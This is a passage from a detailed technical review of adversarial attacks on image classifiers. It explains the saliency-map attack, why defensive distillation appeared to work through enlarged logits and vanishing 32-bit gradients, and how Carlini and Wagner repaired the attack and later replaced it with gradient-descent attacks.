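Combey and colleagues had noticed that the logit conditions do not guarantee a rise in the target's probability, and they derived their weighted rule from the logarithm of that probability:

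∂(log Fₜ)/∂x = (1 − Fₜ) · ∂Zₜ/∂x − Σₖ≠ₜ Fₖ · ∂Zₖ/∂x

If the target's logit rises and the weighted sum over the other classes is negative, both terms push the probability up. Their rule therefore uses the weighted sum in place of β. In the example, it gives A a score of 1.76 and B a score of 0.88, and it rejects C. The rule still multiplies the two quantities, whereas the probability version in effect subtracts one from the other, so the two methods can disagree.

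The logit version has another weakness, because the softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. If pixel A had changed the logits by −2.5, +0.5 and +1.5, which is 1.5 less for each class, its effect on the probabilities would have been the same. But α would have been 0.5 and β −1, so the logit version would have accepted the pixel. The logit version can therefore give different saliency maps for two networks whose probabilities are identical for every image, while the probability version always gives the same map for both.

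### Results on undefended networks

In theory, the example favours the probability version, but the measurements are mixed. Carlini and Wagner tested both versions on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using slightly modified CleverHans code. They copied the network designs from the distillation paper and reached accuracies of 99.5% and 80%. They set no limit on the number of changes and counted any attack that reached its target as a success. With random targets, both versions always succeeded. On MNIST, the logit version changed 56 pixels on average and the probability version 45. On CIFAR-10, the logit version made fewer changes, 58 compared with 110.

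Wiyatno and Xu also compared the two versions on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They distilled their networks at a temperature of 1, which does not enlarge the logits, and found that this distillation made little difference to the attacks. For each image, they counted only the target that the attack reached in the fewest steps.

| Study | Dataset | Target | Logit version, average changes | Probability version, average changes |
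|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | MNIST | Easiest | 20 | 17 |
| | MNIST | Random | 56 | 45 |
| | MNIST | Hardest | 180 | 100 |
| | CIFAR-10 | Easiest | 20 | 25 |
| | CIFAR-10 | Random | 58 | 110 |
| | CIFAR-10 | Hardest | 150 | 240 |
| Wiyatno and Xu | MNIST | Easiest | 52.0 | 17.9 |
| | Fashion-MNIST | Easiest | 45.1 | 17.5 |
| | CIFAR-10 | Easiest | 42.2 | 15.5 |

All these figures come from attacks that brighten pixels. Every attack in the table always succeeded except the logit version on the hardest MNIST targets, which succeeded 98% of the time. Its average of 180 excludes the failures.

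On MNIST, the probability version needed fewer changes in both studies. This casts doubt on the 2015 statement that logits give better results, at least for these networks. On CIFAR-10, the studies disagree, even for the easiest targets. Carlini and Wagner's averages for those targets may include images that the network already misclassified, which needed no change, but this would lower both columns, so it could not explain the reversed order.

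Carlini and Wagner do not comment on the reversal. One possible cause is that the probability version gives almost no weight to classes whose probability is close to zero. It may therefore choose pixels that help the target overtake the current leader but also raise a third class, which the target must then overtake too. The logit version weights the classes equally, which would give some protection against this. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it would not account for Wiyatno and Xu's result on the same dataset.

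The difference matters in any experiment that limits the number of changes. With random CIFAR-10 targets, the probability version averaged 110 changes, just below the limit of 112 that Papernot and colleagues used, so a fair number of individual attacks probably exceeded it. The logit version averaged about half the limit. On undefended networks like Carlini and Wagner's, the choice of version alone could therefore change the reported success rate considerably. Researchers disagree about whether the logit version also gets past defensive distillation.

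Wiyatno and Xu's non-targeted attacks suggest where the logit version loses efficiency. When the attack only had to push an image out of its true class, the gap between the versions nearly closed. The logit version needed 20.0 changes on MNIST and 22.6 on CIFAR-10, while the probability version needed 18.8 and 18.6. This is consistent with the flaw Carlini and Wagner described. In a targeted attack, the true class is usually the main obstacle, but the logit version counts it as just one of the nine classes in β. In the non-targeted attack, α covers only the true class, so the other classes cannot dilute its influence.

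## Defensive distillation and its first results, 2015 to 2016

Hinton and colleagues developed distillation because a large network, or a group of networks whose predictions are averaged, often classifies better than a small one but needs too much computation to serve millions of users. Their procedure trains a second network on the probabilities that a first one outputs. Papernot and colleagues kept most of this procedure but made both networks the same size, because they wanted to make the second network harder to attack, not to reduce computation.

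### Distillation as compression

An ordinary training label, or hard label, gives the correct class a 1 and every other class a 0. A soft label gives each class a probability, which for a badly written 7 might be 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". Hinton and colleagues took a trained large network, raised its temperature until its probabilities were suitably soft, and used them as labels to train the small network at the same high temperature. The small network then ran at T = 1.

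On the 10,000 MNIST test digits, their large network made 67 errors and a small one trained on hard labels made 146. When they also trained the small network to match the large one's soft labels at T = 20, its errors fell to 74. In another test they removed every 3 from the small network's training images, so it could learn about 3s only from how 3-like the large network had rated the other digits. After they corrected its bias against the class it had never seen, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

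Soft labels can carry a lot of information from one network to another. Papernot and colleagues hoped that this information would also help a network withstand adversarial examples.

### The defensive procedure

Defensive distillation has four steps.

1. Train a first network on the images and their hard labels, with the softmax at a high temperature T, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run this network on all the training images, still at temperature T, and record its probabilities.
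3. Train a second network of the same architecture on the same images at temperature T, with the recorded probabilities as labels.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and deploy the second network, the distilled network.

The defender has to train twice, but the deployed network runs as fast as an undefended one. Papernot and colleagues had required this speed, along with little change to the architecture and little loss of accuracy.

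The first network minimises the usual training error,

−(1/n) Σₓ log Fₜ₍ₓ₎(x)

where n is the number of training images, t(x) is the correct class of image x, and F is the softmax output at temperature T. Only the probability of the correct class appears. The error keeps falling as that probability approaches 1, so training keeps pushing the correct logit away from the others.

The distilled network, whose output is Fᵈ, minimises

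−(1/n) Σₓ Σᵢ Fᵢ(x) · log Fᵈᵢ(x)

Every class now contributes to the error in proportion to the probability that the first network gave it. For each image, this error is lowest when Fᵈ equals F, so perfect training would produce a copy of the first network. Papernot and colleagues acknowledge this, and attribute the difference they observed to real training being approximate and using a limited number of images. This is an awkward basis for a defence, because the second round of training helps only to the extent that it fails to copy the first network.

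Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature of a network that had already been trained, whereas defensive distillation trains the first network at the high temperature from the start. Training on hard labels pushes the probability of the correct class toward 1 at any temperature, and at T = 100 the logits must be 100 times further apart to produce the same probability as at T = 1. The distilled network learns to match these probabilities at the same temperature, so it develops similar gaps between its logits, and the gaps remain when the temperature returns to 1. Carlini and Wagner measured this growth in July 2016. If the first network had been trained at T = 1 and its probabilities flattened afterwards, the distilled network would have learned logits of ordinary size.

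### Do soft labels prevent overfitting?

In a May 2016 talk, Papernot and colleagues summed up the intuition behind the defence as "constraining training" and "reducing Jacobian amplitudes". The argument holds only if the benefit also remains when the temperature is set back to 1.

The first part concerns overfitting, where the network fits the training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. A hard label trains the network to be certain even about an 8 that has some of the shapes of a 3. According to Papernot and colleagues, soft labels avoid this and make the network give more sensible outputs for inputs close to each training image.

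Papernot and colleagues supported defensive distillation with a theorem from learning theory. Under this theorem, a learning method generalises to new data if it fits its training data well and is stable, meaning that replacing one training example barely changes the resulting network's loss on any input. They argued that distillation is stable because, with a suitable temperature, two training sets that differ in one example give nearly the same soft labels. But very high temperatures push all soft labels towards an even split when the logits stay moderate, so the labels can be similar simply because they contain little information. Similar labels also do not guarantee similar networks. Papernot and colleagues concede that they did not strictly prove that the distilled network generalises better.

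Even a proof that distillation improves generalisation would not have shown that it protects against attacks, because generalisation concerns new images of the same kind as the training images. Papernot and colleagues themselves point out that an attacker's images are not of that kind. Carlini and Wagner suggest that preventing overfitting might help if adversarial examples lie in "blind spots" of a highly non-linear network, but that there is less reason to expect distillation to remove them if they arise because networks are too close to linear, as Goodfellow and colleagues had argued.

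### Does a high temperature reduce the derivatives?

Papernot and colleagues next claimed that, for fixed logits, raising T reduces the absolute value of every entry in the forward derivative. They reasoned that the formula divides by T and that the softmax also divides the logits by T before taking exponentials. But the second division often increases the absolute values, as the cat example showed.

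With two classes, the effect is easy to calculate. Let g be the gap between the two logits. The derivative of the leading class's probability is

∂F₁/∂x = (1/T) · F₁ · F₂ · ∂g/∂x

The product F₁F₂ is largest when the classes are equally likely and almost zero when one class has a probability near 1. The following values are for a gap of 20 that changes at a rate of 1.

| Temperature | Probability of leading class | Derivative |
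|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999999998 | 0.000000002 |
| 5 | 0.982 | 0.0035 |
| 13 | 0.823 | 0.0112 |
| 100 | 0.550 | 0.0025 |

The derivative peaks at a temperature of about 0.65 times the gap. It shrinks steadily from T = 1 upwards only if the gap is below about 1.5, which corresponds to a leading probability of 82% or less. The claim holds more widely if one compares only T = 1 with T = 100, because the derivative is then smaller at T = 100 for any gap up to about 6, or a leading probability of 99.75%. For more confident predictions, which MNIST networks often make, the derivative is larger at T = 100.

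The condition that the logits stay fixed also fails in practice, because training at temperature T changes them. If they all grow in proportion to T, their derivatives with respect to the pixels grow by the same factor, which cancels the division by T. The network's probabilities at the training temperature are then exactly as sensitive to the pixels as those of an ordinary network at T = 1.

### What happens when the temperature returns to 1

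The deployed network runs at T = 1, so the argument also depends on the reduced sensitivity persisting at this lower temperature. Lowering the temperature sharpens the probabilities but does not change the weights or the order of the classes. From this, Papernot and colleagues reasoned intuitively that the reduced sensitivity is stored in the weights, and added that "further formal analysis is needed".

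Both observations are correct, but they do not support the conclusion. Temperature does not change the order of the classes, so the distilled network assigns each image to the same class at T = 100 as at T = 1. Resetting the temperature therefore neither removes nor creates adversarial examples, but it does change the derivatives of the probabilities. In the two-class example, going from T = 100 back to T = 1 divides the derivative by about 1.2 million.

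An attacker who differentiates the probabilities at T = 1 may get derivatives close to zero, even if the weights are no less sensitive than before. Training at a high temperature could still have improved the weights in some other way, but small derivatives at T = 1 are not evidence that it did.

### Attack success at each temperature

Papernot and colleagues trained a nine-layer convolutional network on each dataset. Without distillation, the networks correctly classified 99.51% of the MNIST test images and 80.95% of the CIFAR-10 test images. The researchers picked 100 test images at random from each dataset and used the saliency-map attack to try to make the network misclassify each image as each of the nine other classes, for a total of 900 attempts per network. They later told Carlini and Wagner that they had used the probability version of the attack.

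As usual, the attack could change at most 112 features, and it again turned each chosen MNIST pixel fully white. For CIFAR-10, whose colour values had been rescaled to between about −2.2 and 2.6, it set each chosen value to 2.

| Training temperature | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 87.89% | 95.89% |
| 1 | 92.78% | 91% |
| 2 | 87.67% | 82.23% |
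| 5 | 67% | 24.67% |
| 10 | 47.56% | 6.78% |
| 20 | 18.23% | 1.34% |
| 30 | 13.23% | 1.44% |
| 40 | 9.34% | 0.45% |
| 50 | 6.23% | 1.45% |
| 100 | 5.11% | 0.45% |

Distillation at T = 1 made little difference on MNIST and slightly raised the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10, so almost all of the protection came at higher temperatures. The success rate on MNIST had nearly reached its lowest level by T = 20, while on CIFAR-10 it was still falling slowly at T = 100.

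The headline figure of 0.45% corresponds to 4 successes in 900 attempts, and 1.34% to 12, so the small differences between the higher temperatures on MNIST mean little. For CIFAR-10 at T = 20, Papernot and colleagues report a drop from 89.9% to 16.76% in their text but from 87.89% to 18.23% in their table. These problems don't cast doubt on the overall fall, since Carlini and Wagner saw the same rapid decline when they ran their own implementation of the attack on networks distilled at temperatures from 1 to 100.

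Papernot and colleagues thought that the success rate levels off once the soft labels are too flat for a higher temperature to flatten further. In support, they reported that the CIFAR-10 network's largest probability averaged 0.72 at T = 1, 0.14 at T = 20 and 0.11 at T = 40, close to the even split of 0.1. The probabilities would hardly have flattened if the logits had grown in proportion to T, so these numbers fit a network whose logits stay about the same size as the temperature rises.

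Defensive distillation had little effect on accuracy. At T = 20, accuracy rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10 and fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST. The largest loss at any temperature was 1.37 percentage points. On MNIST, however, even the drop of 0.46 points nearly doubled the number of errors, from 49 to 95 in 10,000 images, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that soft labels improve generalisation.

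### Derivatives, robustness and confidence

To find out why the attack failed, Papernot and colleagues measured the average size of the derivatives for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Distillation at T = 100 reduced the number of images with an average above 0.001 from 4,763 to 172 and raised the number with an average below 10⁻⁴⁰ from 8 to 7,908. They concluded that distillation had shrunk the derivatives by a factor of more than 10³⁰ and made the network smoother.

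Numbers this small probably did not come from a true smoothing of the network. If the logits respond to the pixels at a normal rate, the derivatives of the softmax are roughly as small as the probability of the runner-up class. For that probability to be 10⁻⁴⁰, the top logit has to exceed the next by about 92. The measurement therefore suggests that the logits had moved far apart, whereas the theoretical argument assumed that they stayed fixed.

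The experiments also used 32-bit numbers, which lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and cannot represent positive values below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so many of the averages may have been exact zeros. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Papernot and colleagues later extended the defence to deal with numerical instabilities.

Papernot and colleagues also tried to measure robustness directly, defining it as the smallest change that makes a network misclassify an image, averaged over all the images it might encounter. Nobody could compute that minimum, so they ran the saliency-map attack on all 10,000 test images with all nine targets and in its place used the fewest features the attack changed for each image. On MNIST, this figure rose from 1.55% of the pixels without distillation to 13.79% at T = 20, an increase of 790%, and peaked at 14.08%. On CIFAR-10,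 it rose from 0.39% to 2.56% of the colour values at T = 50.

Robustness was measured using the attack itself. On MNIST, the average of 14.08% is about 110 pixels, just below the cap of 112. An average this high would result if the attack failed on nearly every image and each failure was counted at the cap. A network would get almost the same score if every image had adversarial examples 15 pixels away but the network's derivatives gave the attack no way of finding them. The robustness figure therefore largely repeats the success rates, and does not show that an attacker has to change nine times as many pixels.

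Finally, the researchers measured confidence. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they recorded the probability of the predicted class if the prediction was correct, and zero if it was wrong. The average rose from 71.85% at T = 1 to 81.06% at T = 20, which they counted as a benefit. Since wrong answers count as zero, the average can't exceed the accuracy, which was 81.39% at T = 20. The distilled network therefore had an average confidence of about 99.6% on the images it classified correctly, even though soft labels were supposed to cure overconfidence.

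### Missing comparisons and adapted attacks

Papernot and colleagues credited much of the improvement to the extra information in the soft labels. Their experiments cannot confirm this, because raising the temperature softened the labels and also changed how both networks trained.

One could separate the effect of the soft labels from that of the high training temperature by taking the first network, which trains on hard labels at a high temperature, setting it back to T = 1, and attacking it. If it resisted the attack as well as the distilled network did, the soft labels could not be the reason. The reported results do not include this comparison.

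Papernot and colleagues left other kinds of perturbation and other distance measures to future work. Their 2015 and 2016 evaluations also included no attack adapted to the defence, although they had suggested two in their own papers. In the paper on the attack, they had recommended taking derivatives of the logits, which avoids the softmax. In the distillation paper, they justified assuming a well-informed attacker by noting that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, so an attacker could prepare them on an undefended network.

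### Malware and the fast gradient sign method, summer 2016

The defence did less well in its first test outside image recognition. In June 2016, *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* applied it to networks that detect malicious Android apps. The input for each app was a list of 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests. The attack could add up to 20 features but not remove any, so that the app would keep working. It chose them one at a time using the derivative of the softmax output.

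The attack got 63% to 69% of previously detected malware past undefended networks of the size used in the defence tests. After distillation, the rate was still around 40%, and 38.5% at its lowest. The distilled networks also missed considerably more unaltered malware.

The study leaves the reason for the weaker effect to future work. The procedure may explain it, because the data is labeled with the high-temperature output of the "originally trained classifiers". If those classifiers were trained at T = 1, as in Hinton and colleagues' version, the distilled networks would have had no large logits to copy. A 2019 study of malware detection, *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, found that distillation at T = 10 added no robustness and lowered accuracy from 93% to 91.6%.

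On images, the defence soon had another apparent success. On 19 July 2016, five days after Carlini and Wagner's first paper on breaking it, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported a test with the fast gradient sign method in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*. They used the same MNIST architecture and attacked all 10,000 test images, shifting every pixel by 0.3. The attack succeeded on 88.03% of the images without distillation and on fewer than 1.5% after distillation at T = 100. For comparison, they wrote that distillation had cut the success of the saliency-map attack from 97% to 0.45%, but the 97% comes from Papernot and colleagues' original tests of the attack, on a different network. The undistilled baseline that matches the 0.45% is 95.89%.

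This result needs a different explanation from the earlier ones, because the fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of each derivative. It moves a pixel as far for a derivative of 10⁻³⁰ as for a derivative of 1, so shrinking the derivatives does not weaken the attack. Either the distilled network had really become harder to fool with shifts of 0.3, or most of its derivatives had become exactly zero, in which case the attack leaves those pixels unchanged. If every derivative were zero for every image, the only "successes" would be images that the network already misclassified. For a distilled MNIST network, these make up about 1% of the test set, which is not far from the reported rate.

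Carlini and Wagner agree that the derivatives are almost always zero, but they don't think this is the whole explanation. Even when an attacker restores the derivatives by dividing the logits by T before the softmax, distillation still holds up against the fast gradient sign method. They write that they are "unable to explain this phenomenon". However, *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) found experimentally that a simple targeted version of the fast gradient sign method does get past defensive distillation.

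The formulas give some reason to expect a targeted version to work. A non-targeted attack tries to increase the error for the correct class c, which is −log F_c. At T = 1, the derivative of this error is

Σₗ Fₗ ∂zₗ/∂x − ∂z_c/∂x

When class c has nearly all the probability, the two terms cancel. A targeted attack instead tries to reduce −log Fₜ for the target class t, and the derivative becomes approximately ∂z_c/∂x − ∂zₜ/∂x, which stays large however confident the network is. But if the software first computes Fₜ and rounds it to zero, the logarithm is undefined and the attacker loses this derivative too. Carlini and Wagner also describe the targeted form of the method, so a difference in how the programs computed the error could explain part of the disagreement.

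## Why the attack failed and how it was repaired, July 2016

On 14 July 2016, Carlini and Wagner published a modified saliency-map attack that made a network distilled at T = 100 misclassify 96.4% of MNIST images as a chosen wrong digit. At that temperature, the original attack had succeeded in 0.45% of attempts. Defensive distillation had stopped the original attack mainly by enlarging the network's logits. An attacker can undo this by dividing the logits, so the modifications are small.

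### How training at a high temperature enlarges the logits

Training at temperature T divides the logits by T before the softmax, so Carlini and Wagner expected the logits to grow in magnitude by a factor of about T.

To check this, they measured the L1 norm of the logits, the sum of their absolute values. The mean was 5.8 (standard deviation 6.4) on an undistilled MNIST network and 482 (standard deviation 457) on a network distilled at T = 100. The ratio of the means is 83, reasonably close to the predicted 100.

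The undistilled figure is oddly low. If the absolute values of ten logits add up to 5.8, no class can have a probability above about 97%, but Papernot and colleagues found average confidences near 99% on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner may have averaged the ten absolute values instead of adding them up, which would not affect the ratio.

The growth fits the tiny derivatives that Papernot and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, but not the nearly even probabilities they reported at high temperatures. They may have obtained those probabilities by raising the temperature of a network already trained at T = 1.

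### Why the probability version stalls

When the defender sets the temperature back to 1, the enlarged logits enter the softmax undivided. Carlini and Wagner explain in their August 2016 paper that, with ten classes, the winning class then gets a probability of 1 − 9ε and each of the others gets about ε, where ε is usually so small that it rounds to 0 in a 32-bit number. The derivatives of the probabilities round to 0 for the same reason. In July they had written only that these derivatives "vanish".

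A 32-bit floating-point number cannot hold positive values below about 10⁻⁴⁵. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) calculates that, in this format, standard softmax software rounds the top probability to exactly 1 once the top logit leads the others combined by more than about 16.6. The other probabilities start to underflow only when the lead reaches about 88.

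The three-class example from the comparison of the two versions shows how this affects the attack. Pixel A, the better choice, changed the three logits by −1, +2 and +3, and pixel B changed them by −1, +1 and −1. In the table, all the logits and their rates of change are multiplied by 30 or by 100, as they would be after training at those temperatures if logits grew exactly in proportion to temperature. These values are calculated, not measured.

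| Factor | Logits (true, target, unlikely) | Target probability | Derivative for A | Derivative for B | Score of A, −αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 2, −6 | 0.119 | 0.315 | 0.210 | 0.099 |
| 30 | 120, 60, −180 | 9 × 10⁻²⁷ | 8 × 10⁻²⁵ | 5 × 10⁻²⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁴⁹, stored as 0 |
| 100 | 400, 200, −600 | 1 × 10⁻⁸⁷, stored as 0 | 4 × 10⁻⁸⁵, stored as 0 | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁵, stored as 0 | 0 |

At a factor of 30, the computer can still store both derivatives, and A's is still 1.5 times as large as B's, so a program that picked the largest derivative would choose A. But the saliency map multiplies α by β, and when the map uses probabilities, β equals −α, so the score is the square of the derivative. That square is too small to store as a 32-bit number, so A and B both score zero, the same as a pixel that fails the sign conditions, and the attack can no longer rank A above B.

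At a factor of 100, the target's probability itself is zero, and so is every derivative, so no way of combining the derivatives can distinguish one pixel from another. An implementation that requires a positive score would stop, while one that takes the first of several equal scores would keep whitening arbitrary pixels until it reached the limit of 112.

Rounding can make the attack reject useful pixels well before anything underflows. The attack computes β partly from the derivative of the leading class. Once that class's probability rounds to exactly 1, the usual backpropagation code loses the part of this derivative that comes from the class's own logit. Suppose brightening a pixel lowers the target's logit at a rate of 1 and the true class's logit at a rate of 3. This raises the target's probability, so α is positive and β should be negative. But the code now counts only the fall in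 the target's logit, which by itself would raise the true class's probability, so it computes a positive β and the attack rejects the pixel. In the example, the lead passes 16.6 at a factor of only 8.3. This may partly explain why the attack's success on MNIST had already fallen to 6.78% at T = 10.

The same arithmetic may explain why the defence needed higher temperatures on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network is less confident, so the gaps between its logits start smaller and have to grow by a larger factor before the derivatives disappear. The large standard deviation that Carlini and Wagner measured on MNIST suggests that the logits of some images stay fairly close together even at T = 100. The few attacks that still succeeded may have started from such images.

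The failure also depended on the use of 32-bit numbers, which Papernot and colleagues chose because graphics processors handle them faster. A 64-bit number can hold values down to about 10⁻³⁰⁸, so in the example neither the derivative for A at a factor of 100 nor its square, about 10⁻¹⁶⁹, would have been rounded to zero. The original attack would have chosen A. On real distilled networks, 64-bit numbers would probably have helped with many images, but not with those that have the largest gaps.

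The attack can fail in the same way without distillation. If someone multiplied the last layer of an undefended network by 100 and left the softmax at T = 1, the probability version of the attack would fail on most images. The network would still classify every possible image as before, so it would have exactly the same adversarial examples.

### The repaired attack

To bring the derivatives back, Carlini and Wagner divide the logits by the training temperature before applying the softmax:

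F̂(x) = softmax(Z(x) / T)

The attack then differentiates F̂, the tempered probabilities, instead of F. In effect, it attacks the network at its training temperature, T. Any image that fools the network at temperature T also fools the deployed network, which runs at temperature 1.

The division undoes the growth of both the logits and their derivatives. In the example with logits of 400, 200 and −600, dividing by 100 gives 4, 2 and −6 again. The derivatives return to 0.315 for A and 0.210 for B, so the attack can choose A.

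The attacker does not need to know T exactly, because the divisor only has to reduce the gaps between the logits to a moderate size. With a divisor of 50 in the same example, the derivatives are 0.106 for A and 0.071 for B, so A still ranks first. A white-box attacker can see how large the logits are and choose a suitable divisor. The attacker can also differentiate the logarithm of the target's probability, if the software computes it directly from the logits. At a factor of 100 and a temperature of 1, the derivatives of the logarithm are 300 for A and 200 for B.

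Later attacks choose the divisor automatically. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier method that divides the logits by the gap between the two largest, and they add a formula that adjusts the scale at each step of the attack (*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*). They tested the formula on 15 defended CIFAR-10 networks, using an attack that makes small changes to all the pixels. On 14 of them, rescaling lowered the measured accuracy under attack by only 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points compared with the ordinary training error. On the other, it lowered accuracy from 79.12% to 40.12%, so numerical problems had made that defence look about twice as good as it was.

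Carlini and Wagner also replaced the product −αβ with the difference α − β, which they found slightly more successful. For probabilities, β = −α, so the product is α² and the difference is 2α, and both rank changes in the same order whenever α is positive. The rules can differ when no available change has a positive α. The product rule then selects nothing, while the difference rule selects the least harmful change. Carlini and Wagner do not explain the small improvement.

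Using the difference also avoids squaring a tiny number. In the example, this change alone would have made the attack work at a factor of 30, where the derivatives were still stored as nonzero values, but not at 100, where they had already become zero.

Their last modification was to rate single pixels instead of pairs, which did not reduce the success rate. The complete rule for choosing a pixel p is

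p* = arg maxₚ ( 2 · ∂F̂ₜ/∂xₚ − Σⱼ ∂F̂ⱼ/∂xₚ )

where "arg max" means the pixel for which the expression is largest. The sum runs over all ten classes, including the target. As with ordinary probabilities, the derivatives of the tempered ones add up to zero, so the sum disappears. What remains is twice the derivative of the target's tempered probability. The repaired attack therefore simply changes whichever pixel raises that probability fastest, recomputes the derivatives and repeats.

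Carlini and Wagner wrote that rating single pixels instead of pairs makes the attack 768 times more efficient, apparently because they took an MNIST image to have 768 pixels instead of 784. If each pair is counted only once, a step needs about 390 times fewer ratings, but it also changes one pixel instead of two. Rating single pixels may also slightly improve the choice of pixels, because the attack recomputes the derivatives after every changed pixel instead of after every two.

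### Results on distilled and undistilled networks

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the defence with the nine-layer MNIST design from the distillation paper and a slightly lower learning rate, which made training converge faster. Their undistilled network reached 99.4% accuracy and their distilled one 99.1%, close to the 2015 figures. They chose T = 100 for the main test because it had been the hardest setting to attack, and confirmed that the repaired attack also worked at other temperatures between 1 and 100. They released the code for training both networks and for the attack on a page titled *Defensive Distillation Attack Code*.

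| Attack | Undistilled network | Network distilled at T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, as run by Papernot and colleagues | 95.89% | 0.45% |
| Repaired, as run by Carlini and Wagner | 86%, with 45 pixels changed on average | 96.4%, with 36.4 pixels changed on average |

The two rows come from separately trained networks, but the architecture, the dataset and the limit of 112 pixels are the same. Carlini and Wagner do not report how many images they attacked. They describe the attack as turning pixels fully on or fully off, while the original experiment only brightened them. The selection rule they print covers only brightening, so it is unclear how much this difference mattered. None of these differences could plausibly explain an increase from 0.45% to 96.4%.

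The result also corrects the robustness figure from 2015, because each success is an actual image that the distilled network misclassifies. Papernot and colleagues had estimated that an attacker needed to change an average of 110 pixels, or about 14%, to fool a distilled MNIST network. The repaired attack changed an average of 36.4 pixels, or 4.6%, in its successful attempts. The earlier estimate was also supposed to cover only the easiest of the nine targets for each image, which should have made it lower.

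In the second row, the repaired attack succeeded more often against the distilled network than against the ordinary one, and with fewer changes to the input. Carlini and Wagner warn that this is "not an entirely fair comparison", because they had designed their changes to the attack to work against distilled networks. They conclude only that the distilled network is no more secure than the ordinary one, not that distillation made it easier to attack.

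The divisor may have made the attack less effective against the undistilled network. Carlini and Wagner do not state which value they used. If they kept T = 100, the attack would have divided logits of ordinary size by 100, making all the tempered probabilities nearly equal. In the three-class example, logits of 4, 2 and −6 would become 0.04, 0.02 and −0.06, and each class would get a probability of about one third. The unlikely class would then count almost as much as the true one. The derivatives would be 0.0025 for pixel A and 0.0045 for pixel B, so the attack would choose B, the worse pixel. It would rank pixel C from the earlier example above both, even though C makes the target less likely at T = 1. An attack tuned to the undistilled network would probably have done better than 86%, as the original attack did.

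### Finding out why an attack fails

Papernot and colleagues had considered whether an attacker who knew about the defence could exploit that knowledge, and had written that it was not clear how. An attacker could do so by dividing by the temperature. Carlini and Wagner concluded that when an attack fails against a new defence, researchers should find out why before they credit the defence, because the attack may have failed for "superficial reasons" that a small modification removes. The saliency-map attack's designers had never claimed that it found the smallest possible change, so stopping it did not show that other attacks would fail.

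Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone who proposes a defence look for an argument that attackers cannot adapt existing attacks to it, and then test it against attacks designed specifically for it. They do not ask for tests against every possible future attack, which would be impossible. Papernot and colleagues could have found the problem with either of two simple checks, counting how many of the derivatives were exactly zero or running the attack on the distilled network at its training temperature, T = 100. Since temperature does not affect the predicted class, a high success rate at that temperature would have shown that the deployed network was just as vulnerable.

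Carlini and Wagner's first diagnosis was not quite right either, because it mostly concerned the logit version of the attack, not the one Papernot and colleagues had used. The repair still worked because it deals directly with the vanishing derivatives.

Papernot and McDaniel's July 2016 report on the fast gradient sign method did not mention the repaired attack, but they accepted the diagnosis the following year. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), they wrote that the defence "destroys gradients essential to the heuristics of attacks" such as the saliency-map attack, and they redesigned it partly to remove its "numerical instabilities".

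Adapting the attack took only three small changes once its weakness was known, but Carlini does not regard this as typical. In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"* (Carlini, 2022), he wrote that attacks which use a clever rule to pick pixels greedily work on undefended networks but are exceptionally hard to adapt to test a defence. He argued that a defended network is at least twice as hard to attack, so a researcher whose basic attack is already as clever as they can make it will be unable to adapt it. He recommends starting from ordinary gradient descent, which researchers understand well from training neural networks.

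## Stronger attacks, transfer and a revised defence, 2016 to 2017

Carlini and Wagner's repaired saliency-map attack still picked pixels greedily and never reversed a choice. In August 2016 they published three attacks that use gradient descent instead, one each for the L0, L2 and L-infinity distances. All three always reached their target class on networks distilled at T = 100, without any correction for temperature.

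### The logit margin

Gradient descent needs a formula for how far an image is from being assigned to the target class t. Carlini and Wagner compared seven and chose one based on the gap between the target's logit and the highest of the other logits:

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

With κ set to 0, f is positive while any other class leads the target and zero once the target has caught up. The L2 attack then searches for the change δ that minimises

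‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

The first term keeps the change small and the second pushes the image towards the target class. The constant c balances the two, and the attack finds a suitable value for it by binary search. To keep every pixel between 0 and 1, the attack sets each one to ½(tanh(w) + 1) and adjusts w, which can take any value.

This search still works when the logits are large. In the earlier three-class example, with logits of 4, 2 and −6, the target is 2 below the true class. Pixel A reduces this margin at a rate of 3 and pixel B at a rate of 2, while pixel C increases it at a rate of 1. If training at T = 100 multiplies all the logits by 100, the margin becomes 200 and the rates become 300, 200 and 100. Nothing underflows, and the order of the pixels stays the same. Because f is also 100 times larger, dividing c by 100 restores exactly the original problem, and the binary search can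 find that value.

The margin also avoids the flaw that led the logit version of the saliency-map attack to select pixel C. It compares the target's logit only with the highest logit among the other classes, so a pixel does not improve the margin by greatly lowering the logit of an unlikely class.

Logits also worked better on ordinary networks. When Carlini and Wagner computed the same margin from probabilities on an undistilled MNIST network, the attack reached a random target in 44% of attempts, compared with 100% using logits. They traced the problem to the constant c. For one formula based on probabilities, the average derivative was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search was therefore around half a million times too large by the end, when the search should have been keeping the change to the image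 small. Distillation makes this worse because the derivatives at the start are usually exactly zero.

### Removing pixels instead of adding them

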